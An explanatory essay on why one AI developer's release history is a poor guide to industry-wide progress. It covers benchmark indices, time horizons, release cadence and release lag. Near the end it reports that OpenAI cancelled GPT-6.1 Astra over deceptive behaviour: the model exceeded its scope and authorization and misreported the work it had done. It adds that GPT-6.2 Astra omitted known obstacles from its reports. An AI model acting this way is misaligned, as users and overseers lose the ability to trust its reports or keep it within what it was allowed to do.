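# Inferring Industry-Wide AI Progress from One Developer's Releases

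## What does a release history record, and what is it used to infer?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell or give away access to some of them. The *release history* of such a company, or *developer*, is a dated list of the models it has made available, with any measurements of how capable each one is. Nobody can directly observe the progress of AI as a whole, so forecasters, journalists and officials tend to judge it from release histories, often from just one developer's.

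A clear case came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, twenty-nine months after GPT-4, and many people found it underwhelming. *New Scientist* wrote that the model's "modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down", and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Researchers voiced similar doubts in CTech's *AI plateau?*, while Obsolete collected the headlines to dispute them in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

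To conclude that AI is slowing because OpenAI's new model is a small step, one must assume that OpenAI released roughly the best model it could build, that its rivals were faring about as well, and that the size of one step shows how fast AI is progressing. There were grounds to doubt all three assumptions with GPT-5.

A developer may have a model well before releasing it. OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in December 2024. Wildeford recalled in *GPT-5* that o3's scores went well beyond what people then anticipated, and that the rollout was slow and underwhelming by comparison. A release can also reflect the developer's motives. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), on Redwood Research's blog, a forecaster lowered his odds that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person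 can) would arrive before 2029. A reader replied that OpenAI might simply have wanted the smallest model that would match its competitors, since a small model is cheap to serve. Outsiders had no way to check this guess, but it fits the release as well as slower progress does. The forecaster answered that GPT-5 had mostly been the occasion for writing up a year's worth of evidence.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a post also titled *GPT-5*, quoted one rough reading of a popular benchmark index, according to which OpenAI seemed to be slowing, Anthropic was improving steadily, and Google had just had its breakthrough with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who followed only Google that summer would have reached a very different conclusion about AI progress than someone who followed only OpenAI.

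How large an advance a release seems to be depends on what it is compared with. Mowshowitz thought GPT-5 looked like a minor advance because o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the progress since GPT-4. Understanding AI had argued that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was the model everyone had expected OpenAI to call GPT-5. Companies choose their version numbers, and a different choice would have made the big step appear at a different release. Obsolete similarly complained that people compared GPT-5 with competitors only a few months old, but remembered GPT-4 in comparison with the much older technology it had replaced.

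### Four quantities

Suppose there are three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and that some reliable test gives every model a score. On 1 June things stand like this:

| Developer | Best released model | Best internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 140 | 152 |
| Birch | 146 | 147 |
| Cedar | 143 | 149 |

An outsider can find a developer's *released best* in its release history, but usually only the developer's staff know its *internal best*. The *public frontier* is the highest score among all released models, which is Birch's 146 on 1 June. The *internal frontier* is the highest score among all the models any developer has, released or not, which is Alder's 152 on the same date.

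Suppose Alder now releases a new model that scores 142 and is very cheap to run. The public frontier stays at 146, and the internal frontier doesn't move either. An observer who follows only Alder sees a two-point gain and a product that trails Birch's, and may well conclude that AI has slowed down, when the release is only evidence about Alder's product line. If Alder had released its 152 model instead, the public frontier would have jumped six points at once, even though that model already existed. And if Cedar finishes a model that scores 155 in July and keeps it in-house, the internal frontier rises by three points but no release history changes.

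Outsiders seldom see AI developers' most capable internal models. They came closest in the spring of 2026, when METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined those models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The examination did not include xAI or the Chinese developers.

### Level, rate and cadence

A *level* is how capable a model is on a given date, and a *rate* is how much the level changes per month or year. A developer can have a lower level than a competitor but a higher rate. For example, if Cedar went from 131 to 143 over the past year while Birch went from 138 to 146, Cedar is behind Birch but improving 50% faster. This is often true of developers who are catching up, and their rate is a poor guide to the leader's rate.

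Calculating a rate of progress takes two scores and their dates. The claim that "AI is slowing" compares two rates, so it needs at least three dated scores. A disappointing launch adds only one score, and whether it marks a slowdown depends on which two earlier models the observer compares it with and on the time between the releases.

*Release cadence* is how often a developer releases models, regardless of how much each one improves. Suppose Alder releases a model every two months and gains two points each time, while Birch releases one every six months and gains six. Both improve by one point a month, though Birch's launches will seem more dramatic. Cedar releases a model every month and gains half a point each time, so it releases most often but improves half as fast as the other two.

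Something like the contrast between Alder and Birch has shaped impressions of the real industry. Interconnects, in *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, attributed the feeling of slower progress to releases so frequent that each step was small, though together the steps added up to a great deal. According to a count by Jaeho Lee of the research organisation Epoch AI, reported by The Decoder, GPT-4 led Epoch's capability ranking for about a year, but since early 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The jumps between leaders are now smaller as well as more frequent.

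Counting launches can also mislead because one model may be released under more than one name. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from four companies between 9 and 18 November. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has vetted. Google's three entries carry new names in place of its old "Pro" and "Flash" labels, which makes it harder to match each model to its predecessor. Measures of capability also miss some improvements, such as lower prices. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the previous version, and Obsolete put the price of processing a million tokens (words or chunks of words) at $37.50 for GPT-4 and $3.44 for GPT-5.

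### Two yardsticks

Measuring how large a step was requires a scale that still works years later, which individual tests generally don't provide. On MMLU, a broad quiz of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent and GPT-4 scored 86, leaving GPT-5 only a few points to gain. When Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* writer which benchmarks he had based his verdict on, he named MMLU and a coding test with the same problem.

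The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one way to address this problem. Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score per model, using models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Models that do well on harder benchmarks score higher. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Epoch AI stresses that a score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and the scale has no upper limit. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results to score a model, and it refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score can shift a little even though the model hasn't changed. The index's weaknesses are that a model that excels in one specialty may get a low score and that a developer can tune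 its models to the benchmarks.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited thousands of papers that test language models and compared the models in each with the highest-scoring one publicly available at the time. The tested models trailed by a median of about 10 ECI points, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). They also estimated that just over half of the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the particular models tested.

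The other yardstick is METR's *time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It has the advantage of being measured in hours and minutes. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the working time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. If a model has a horizon of two hours, METR would predict that it has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at a task that takes a person two hours.

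A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks between an hour and a half and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used to measure task length are for someone new to the project, more like a freelancer in the first week than a long-standing employee.

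When the ECI launched, Epoch found that a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. But the two scales measure different things, and this rule of thumb may not last.

GPT-5 seemed a small step when it was released in August 2025, but measured by time horizon, progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as fast as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. Obsolete partly conceded that this was a slowdown. However, GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, while GPT-5 came only 29 months after GPT-4. A 36-fold increase takes a little over five doublings, or one every 6.6 months, and a 25-fold increase takes about 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. The difference between those rates is too small to support a claim that progress sped up, but there is no slowdown on this measure across these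 three models.

### The running maximum

Analysts estimating a trend usually discard models that set no record. The *running maximum* is the best score so far, so it never falls. If five releases score 140, 138, 144, 143 and 149 in date order, their running maximum is 140, 140, 144, 144 and 149. METR draws its trend line using only models whose horizon exceeds every earlier one, as *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains. This method gives a developer's best released score over time when applied to that developer's releases, and the public frontier when applied to everyone's.

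Tracking the running maximum makes sense because a cheap model at 138 doesn't undo the 140 that came before it. But noise in the scores can hide progress. If the model at 144 should have scored 142, and the next one accurately scored 143, the running maximum hides a real advance. A flat stretch can also mean only that nobody measured the model that broke the record. METR warns readers against treating its horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. It skips some releases, and its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a figure. It also considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

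### Why people rely on one developer

The main reason to judge a field by one company is that the company has the best data and has it first. A developer can score a model while it is still in training, while METR's evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks once it has access, and Epoch has to wait for enough benchmark results to accumulate. Developers also know things that no benchmark captures, such as how much computing power a training run used. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders find it hard to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies.

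Developers occasionally disclose internal records. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI published a series on the perplexity of its base models over time, as Zvi noted in *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. Anthropic went much further and let METR study its internal records. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute and efficiency, and held about 15 interviews with staff. He thought the unreleased models were decisive, because someone looking only at the public models could still argue that Anthropic's pace hadn't changed apart from one jump, but that argument failed once the internal models were included. Readers have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found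 most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

After METR concluded that Anthropic had sped up, the inference drawn from GPT-5 soon reappeared in the opposite direction, from one company's acceleration to the whole field's. AP's report, which Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), kept to Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) drew on the same assessment, but its title names no company. Cotra may be right about the field. Access to Anthropic's unreleased models closes much of the gap between what Anthropic has released and what it has built, but it makes inferring rivals' progress from Anthropic's no easier than inferring it from OpenAI's was in August 2025.

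## Does the pace of one developer's releases show how fast it is improving?

A developer can improve quickly by releasing models often or by making each one much better than the last. Its rate of improvement is the product of the two:

*rate of improvement = releases per year × average gain per release*

This holds by definition, as long as "gain" means a rise in the developer's best score, so that a release which falls short of that best counts as a gain of zero. Anyone who follows the news knows roughly how often a company launches models. Finding the average gain takes careful testing, and without it the number of launches says little. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, with data up to 1 September 2026, five large American developers compare as follows:

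| Developer | Models scored in 2026 | Best score, end of 2025 | Best score, 1 September 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | 155.07 | 161.71 | 6.64 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 149.97 | 162.48 | 12.51 |
| Google | 7 | 153.06 | 157.12 | 4.06 |
| xAI | 4 | 146.91 | 156.15 | 9.24 |
| Meta | 3 | 133.03 | 155.16 | 22.13 |

OpenAI has the most entries and Meta the fewest, but Meta's best score rose more than three times as much as OpenAI's. Anthropic and Google have seven entries each, yet Anthropic gained three times as much as Google. Meta was catching up, since its best model at the end of 2025, Llama 4 Maverick, trailed OpenAI's best by 22 points. Five developers over eight months are too few to establish a general rule, but they are enough to show that counting launches is not a reliable way to measure progress.

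### What counts as a release

Even the number of launches is less certain than it looks. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, and its best score rose 11.71 points in between. The same table supports at least three answers to how many releases that took:

| What is counted | Number | Per year | Average gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scored model after GPT-5 | 11 | 15.51 | 1.06 | 16.5 |
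| Every launch day | 7 | 9.87 | 1.67 | 16.5 |
| Every model that beat OpenAI's previous best | 5 | 7.05 | 2.34 | 16.5 |

The rate of improvement is the same however many releases you count, because counting more of them lowers the average gain per release. But someone who knows only the number of releases could double OpenAI's apparent pace just by including its small models.

Developers now sell most models in several sizes. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and followed it twelve days later with Mini and Nano versions, which scored 7 and 10 points lower. These smaller versions are useful to customers who want cheaper answers, but they don't show the best OpenAI can do. In July it released three sizes of GPT-5.6 on one day, named Sol, Terra and Luna, and none set a new record. The best of them, Sol, scored 161.1, just below the 161.7 that GPT-5.5 Pro had reached in April. OpenAI also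 often launches a standard model together with a Pro variant that uses more computing power on each answer, which adds to the number of releases.

Developers also update models without renaming them. Epoch AI scored three versions of GPT-4o, from May, August and November 2024, and the last scored only half a point higher than the first. An update can also score lower than the version before it. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about four points below the March original, and the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the March version, though in both cases the uncertainty ranges overlap.

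Version numbers don't help much in judging improvement. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, while GPT-5.2 scored 3.3 points above it. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 15 points below GPT-5.5.

Counting rows in the raw data is also an unreliable way to count releases. In the download that accompanies its analysis of how long each model led the index, Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.6 at least five times, once for each setting of how long the model may think before it answers. These rows all have the same ECI score because they are the same model. Other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex of September 2025, have no ECI score. The download also gives two dates for o3, a publication date in December 2024 and a release date in April 2025. The gap between them depends partly on the company's choices, which the next section discusses.

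### The time between a developer's own records

One way around most of these problems is to count only the releases that beat the developer's previous best, and to measure the time between them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* for eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and Alibaba. The paper is mainly about a simulated market of AI companies, testers, customers and regulators. They used the pace at which real developers set records in Epoch AI's benchmark archive to choose a realistic delay for publishing scores on benchmarks with secret questions.

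They call their measure *K_advance*. For one developer and one benchmark, they sorted the results by date, followed the running maximum, and noted each date on which it rose. K_advance is the average gap between those dates, in months. If a developer set records in January, March and September, the gaps are two months and six, and K_advance is four. With *n* records at dates *t₁* to *tₙ*, the intermediate dates cancel out:

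*K_advance = (tₙ − t₁) / (n − 1)*

A gap requires at least two records, so Dave and colleagues dropped every pairing of developer and benchmark that had fewer.

They began with 24 benchmarks and dropped four. On three of these (Aider-Polyglot and the first two versions of ARC-AGI), outsiders and developers submit so many variants of the same model that results arrive several times a month, far more often than new models launch. The fourth, LiveBench, changes its questions continually. The other 20 include the ECI and cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, computer security and work as an autonomous agent.

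Three of the 20 tests, the older MMLU, GSM8K and BBH, had *saturated*, meaning that leading models already scored close to the maximum. Dave and colleagues kept these tests but ignored results after the last date any developer set an overall record. Otherwise, a developer with little room left to improve on an old test would appear to have slowed down.

For five of the eight developers, they report separate figures:

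| Developer | Benchmarks | Records | Median gap (months) | Mean gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 127 | 2.57 | 4.39 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 117 | 2.88 | 3.08 |
| xAI | 8 | 23 | 3.03 | 2.94 |
| Google | 17 | 74 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Meta | 9 | 47 | 4.75 | 5.21 |

Across subjects, the typical developer's gap ranged from about two and a half months in reasoning to three and a quarter months on the ECI, and Dave and colleagues chose three months for their simulation. OpenAI has the shortest median gap but the second-longest mean, so it must have a few very long gaps and many short ones. The researchers warn that Meta's median is long partly because it appears on few of the benchmarks.

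K_advance measures only how often a company sets a new record, not by how much, so the table doesn't rank these companies by how fast they improve. OpenAI's best ECI score rose 0.3 points in the 61 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, then 4.8 points in the 65 days between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. The two gaps count almost equally towards K_advance, though the second gain was sixteen times as large. Meta has the longest median gap of the five companies but made the largest gain in 2026.

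Luck can also create records. GPT-5 Pro's 90 percent uncertainty range on the ECI runs from 148.9 to 152.5, which includes GPT-5's 150.0, so its record may not reflect any advance. In the simulation that Dave and colleagues built, each new published score is the higher of the old score and a fresh, noisy measurement. A score produced that way tends to rise even if the model never improves, and it rises faster for a developer that submits more often. Epoch AI accepts the same weakness when it tracks which model leads the whole field. It counts any increase as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would last somewhat longer if it required a statistically significant increase.

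K_advance can hide a slowdown because its formula stops at the last record. If a developer set a record every three months until last autumn and has set none since, its K_advance is still three months. Dropping the pairings with fewer than two records also hides slow progress, since it removes the benchmarks on which a developer has barely moved. Because each figure averages over several years, it doesn't show whether a company is speeding up or slowing down. These limitations matter little for a simulation that needs only one plausible interval.

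### Why progress arrives in steps

A developer's releases will be uneven even if its research improves steadily. Training a leading model can occupy a large cluster of chips for months, and the developer often has little worth selling until the run ends. Better chips arrive in bulk when a new data centre opens, so the computing power available for the next run can jump. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and GPT-4.5 about 3.8 × 10²⁶, eighteen times as many. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about a sixth of GPT-4.5's.

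A larger training run doesn't guarantee a larger improvement in capability. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, and GPT-5 reached 150 with much less training compute than GPT-4.5. The difference came from the new training method behind reasoning models such as o1 and its smaller relative o1-mini. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 7.6 points above the version of GPT-4o released five weeks earlier. The full o1 added another six points in December. Epoch AI dates a speed-up across the whole frontier to 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the spread of reasoning models.

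A new product line can have the same effect. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Claude Fable 5, which scored 4.75 points higher, twelve days later. That works out to an implausible 145 points a year. The same calculation over a few months produces rates that look reasonable but are wrong for the same reason.

Birch, the imaginary developer, releases a model every six months and gains six points each time. Suppose that its internal capability rises by exactly one point every month. The true rate is then 12 points a year, but Birch's best released score stays flat for six months and then jumps by six points. The rate an observer measures therefore depends on which months they look at, even though the true rate is constant. A nine-month period includes either one jump or two, which gives a rate of 8 or 16 points a year. A five-month period includes either no jumps or one,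 which gives a rate of zero or about 14.

If a developer launches models regularly, the error is always less than the height of one step divided by the length of the window. With six-point steps, the error could approach 8 points a year over a nine-month window, but it stays below 2 points a year over a three-year window. Longer windows therefore limit the error more, but they also take longer to show a real change of pace.

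Estimates of a developer's rate of improvement are least reliable when people most want them. On launch day, the measurement period ends just after a step up in capability, which tends to make the rate too high. After months without a launch, when commentators start to ask whether progress has stalled, the period may end just before the next step, which makes the rate too low.

A developer's measured annual gain depends as much on where the year starts as on where it ends. On 10 December 2025, OpenAI's best score was 13.7 points above its level a year earlier. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, and the gain over the year rose by a third, to 18.4 points. Six days after that, it fell by a third, to 12.4 points, without a new model, because the year now began on the day OpenAI released o1 instead of just before it.

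### Five OpenAI models

The same effect appears throughout OpenAI's releases since GPT-4. The table below shows the slope from each of five well-known models to the next, based on Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. The last column pairs the low end of Epoch's 90 percent range for one model in each step with the high end for the other.

| Step | Days | Gain | Points per year | Widest range |
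|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) to GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | 426 | 2.6 | 2.2 | −5 to 8 |
| GPT-4o to o1 (17 December 2024) | 218 | 13.9 | 23 | 17 to 33 |
| o1 to GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 233 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 10 to 14 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April 2026) | 259 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 13 to 21 |

Read in order, the slopes seem to show that the company barely improved at first, then improved rapidly, then slowed by half, and then regained some of that speed. The average over the three years is 11.4 points a year.

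Only one of those changes is well supported. OpenAI improved faster between GPT-4o and o1 than between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, even with the scores at the unfavourable ends of their ranges. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o could easily have been a small decline or a moderate gain, because few benchmarks from 2023 still distinguish between models and GPT-4's score could be anywhere from 121 to 130. The ranges for the last two steps overlap, so the apparent recovery after GPT-5 might not have happened.

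Pairing the extremes exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, since errors in two models' scores often go in the same direction. The last two ranges, however, are too narrow, because the September table anchors its scale by setting GPT-5's score at 150 and so gives it no range. An earlier edition of the table, used for the analysis that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in July, gave GPT-5 a range of 147.3 to 156.3 and most other models wider ranges than the September table does. With those figures, the slope could be anywhere from −1 to 25 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, and from 3 to 32 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

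The central scores moved much less between the two editions. From July to September, GPT-4's score rose from 125.8 to 126.2 and GPT-5.5 Pro's from 161.3 to 161.7. With these revisions, the first slope falls from 2.6 to 2.2 and the last rises from 15.9 to 16.5. Revisions can change the slope more over shorter periods. In an Epoch AI edition with models up to December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 2.0 points above GPT-5, and in the current edition it scores 3.3 points above. This raises the slope over the four months between their releases from 5.9 to 9.6 points a year, although neither model changed.

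A larger problem is that the last step compares a standard model with a Pro variant. The slope from GPT-5 to the standard GPT-5.5 is 12.2 points a year, close to the earlier 11.5, while the slope from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro is 21. The standard models kept about the same pace afterwards, averaging 12.0 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the apparent speed-up after GPT-5 therefore comes from the choice of variant. Pro models are still real products with real abilities, and someone who wants to know the best OpenAI has released should include them. Standard and Pro comparisons are useful for different questions, but switching variants partway through makes the difference between them look like progress over time.

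There is a similar choice at the start. "From GPT-4 to GPT-5" sounds like a definite interval, but GPT-4 had several versions:

| Starting version | ECI | Points per year to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.9 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 127.6 | 16.9 |

When Epoch AI compared the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the one before, it couldn't find results for the original GPT-4 on three of the benchmarks it wanted. It used the June 2023 version for two of them and the April 2024 version for the third. It described the resulting gains as loose lower bounds, which makes sense if each update improved on the original. But the June version scored lower than the original on the ECI, although the difference is within the margin of error.

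### Google's quiet half-year

Google's release history over the same period would have made a forecaster too optimistic at first and then too pessimistic. On 17 November 2025, Google's best ECI score was 13.2 points higher than a year before. The next day it released Gemini 3 Pro, which put it ahead of every other developer and raised its one-year gain to 20.4 points.

Google then set no new industry-wide record through June 2026. In Epoch AI's September table, the public frontier rose 9.4 points between 18 November and 9 June, from Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1 to Claude Fable 5's 162.5, and OpenAI released four record-setting models in between. Google's best score rose 1.6 points over the same period, with the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. At an annual rate, the frontier rose about 17 points and Google's best score rose less than 3.

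The size of the contrast depends on the edition of Epoch AI's table. The July edition still had Fable 5 slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so Fable 5 set no record and the frontier rose 7.9 points. In the September edition, the lowest plausible scores for both models are above the highest plausible score for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The July ranges are wider and overlap, so the contrast is less certain there.

Between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, Google released five other models that Epoch AI scored, and none beat 3.1 Pro. Most belonged to smaller and cheaper lines. Within the Flash line, which Google positions below Pro, the best score rose from 151.7 in December to 157.1 in August, or about 8 points a year. Google's running maximum does not show most of that improvement, because for six months the small models were catching up with a larger one that Google had already released.

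On 13 August, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 2.5 points, ending a 175-day wait for a new record. K_advance calculated on the ECI the day before would have left out that wait, because it hadn't ended yet. The table lists no new Pro model from Google after February, but it doesn't show whether Google had nothing better or had a better model and held it back.

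## How do a company's choices separate what it releases from what it has built?

The *release lag* is the time between when a developer builds a model and when it releases it. For OpenAI's o3, the lag was roughly four months, counting from the public demonstration. A constant lag would have little effect on estimates of how fast a developer is improving. But companies choose when to release each model, and in 2026 several held models back, dropped them, or sold them only to selected customers.

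### What a changing lag does to the measured rate

Let *C(t)* be the capability of a developer's best internal model at time *t*, and *R(t)* the capability of its best released model. If the best released model was the developer's internal best a time *L(t)* earlier, then

*R(t) = C(t − L(t))*

Suppose internal capability grows at a steady rate *g*. If the lag stays the same, each month that passes gives the public one more month of the developer's progress. If the lag grows by a week during that month, the public gets a week less. By the chain rule of calculus, the observed rate is

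*R′(t) = g(1 − L′(t))*

where *L′* is how fast the lag is growing. With a constant lag, *L′* is zero and the observed rate equals *g*. The released level is still too low, by *g* times the lag. For a developer that gains 15 points a year and always waits four months, the shortfall is five points, but anyone who measures its rate of improvement will get the right answer.

Suppose that Alder, one of the imaginary developers, gains 15 points a year internally while its lag grows from two months to six over the year. On 1 January, the public has what Alder had built by the previous 1 November. On the next 1 January, it has what Alder had built by 1 July. The public has received only eight months of progress in twelve months, worth 10 points. The formula gives the same result. The lag grew by four months in twelve, so *L′* is one third and the observed rate is 15 × ⅔ = 10 points a year. If the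 lag shrinks from six months to two instead, the public receives sixteen months of progress in a year.

| Lag at start of year | Lag at end of year | Internal progress released | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 12 months | 15 points |
| 2 months | 6 months | 8 months | 10 points |
| 6 months | 2 months | 16 months | 20 points |

Alder's research moves at the same speed in all three rows, but an observer would conclude that it was improving twice as fast in the last row as in the second.

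Forecasters know the observed rate and have to work backward to *g*, using the rearranged formula *g = R′ / (1 − L′)*. If a developer's released models improved by 10 points in a year, its internal rate was 10 points if the lag stayed constant, 15 if the lag grew by four months, and 7.5 if it shrank by four months. The release history is the same in all three cases, so more careful testing of the released models won't show which case is true.

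Measuring over a longer period reduces the error, as it does with uneven releases. If Alder's lag grows by the same four months over three years instead of one, the observed rate is 13.3 points a year, much closer to the true 15. A shrinking lag can make a developer look fast only for a limited time, because the lag can't fall below zero.

The formula assumes a steady *g*. If the pace changes, even a constant lag delays when the change appears in releases. For example, if Cedar doubles its rate of improvement in January and always waits six months to release, its releases won't show the faster pace until July.

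### Models that companies held back

Outsiders can sometimes roughly estimate the lag between building a model and releasing it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post about how the company's researchers use AI, describes experiments on "Astra-class" models from 20 July onwards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI therefore had models of this class at least 45 days before the public did. Its models have recently improved by roughly 12 to 16 ECI points a year, or one and a half to two points in 45 days.

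The released version's lag could be shorter if OpenAI finished it in August, or longer if it existed well before 20 July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that employees got access in late July. The guess is plausible, but he based it on a single curve, which shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from around $150 to around $600 by late August.

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity abilities. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes similar arrangements at three companies. Anthropic has a programme called Glasswing, OpenAI has one called Daybreak, and Google reserves its Flash Cyber model for vetted defenders. Futurum Group concludes that what businesses can buy off the shelf is "by design, a step behind" what the companies know their models can do.

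A restricted model has one release date for vetted customers and another for everyone else, and an analyst has to choose which to use. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart in May, though most of the chart's readers couldn't use the model. An analyst who waits for a public version, rather than counting Mythos Preview as released, will see a longer lag between what Anthropic builds and what it releases, and a larger next step in capability.

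Anthropic has kept this arrangement since the preview, and still restricts Mythos 5.2 while selling its twin, Fable 5.2, to everyone. The public may therefore be barely behind on ordinary coding or mathematics tests, but in hacking it is behind by whatever Fable's safeguards block. OpenAI has done much the same with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, at launch only a small, separately approved group would get the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. Using a single lag for a whole company is therefore a simplification.

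On 28 September, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users what work it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026).

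Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, adds that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had improved in other respects and was less inclined to avoid tasks.

On 17 November, 50 days after confirming the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Poor reporting was one of the two faults OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1 Astra, so the new release doesn't show that OpenAI fixed it. Outsiders also can't tell how close GPT-6.1 came to passing.

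OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, with no Astra release in between. During that gap, the best released Astra model got one day older every day, so *L′* was one and the observed rate was zero. The gap appears only in the Astra line. OpenAI did sell a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, since IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol kept its prices. Someone who saw 6.1 in a list of releases could easily assume that OpenAI had released its best 6.1 model too.

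In October, United Daily News reported in *Google unveils most advanced Gemini AI model* that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google has dropped the "Pro" label, so it will probably never release a model by that name.

An abandoned version is harder to interpret than a shelved one with a published reason. Google may have skipped a strong model because a better one was nearly ready. In that case, its internal capability was rising all along, and only the delay between building and releasing models grew. Alternatively, the model may have disappointed, in which case the flat stretch in Google's release history reflected slow internal progress. GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to interpret because OpenAI said what was wrong with it, and the faults it named were in the model's behaviour.

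In September, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. A delay like this adds to the lag between building a model and releasing it. To correct Meta's rate for the delay, an outsider would need to know when the model was ready as well as when it came out, because the stated reason doesn't show how long the delay was.

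### Delaying a model and slowing its development

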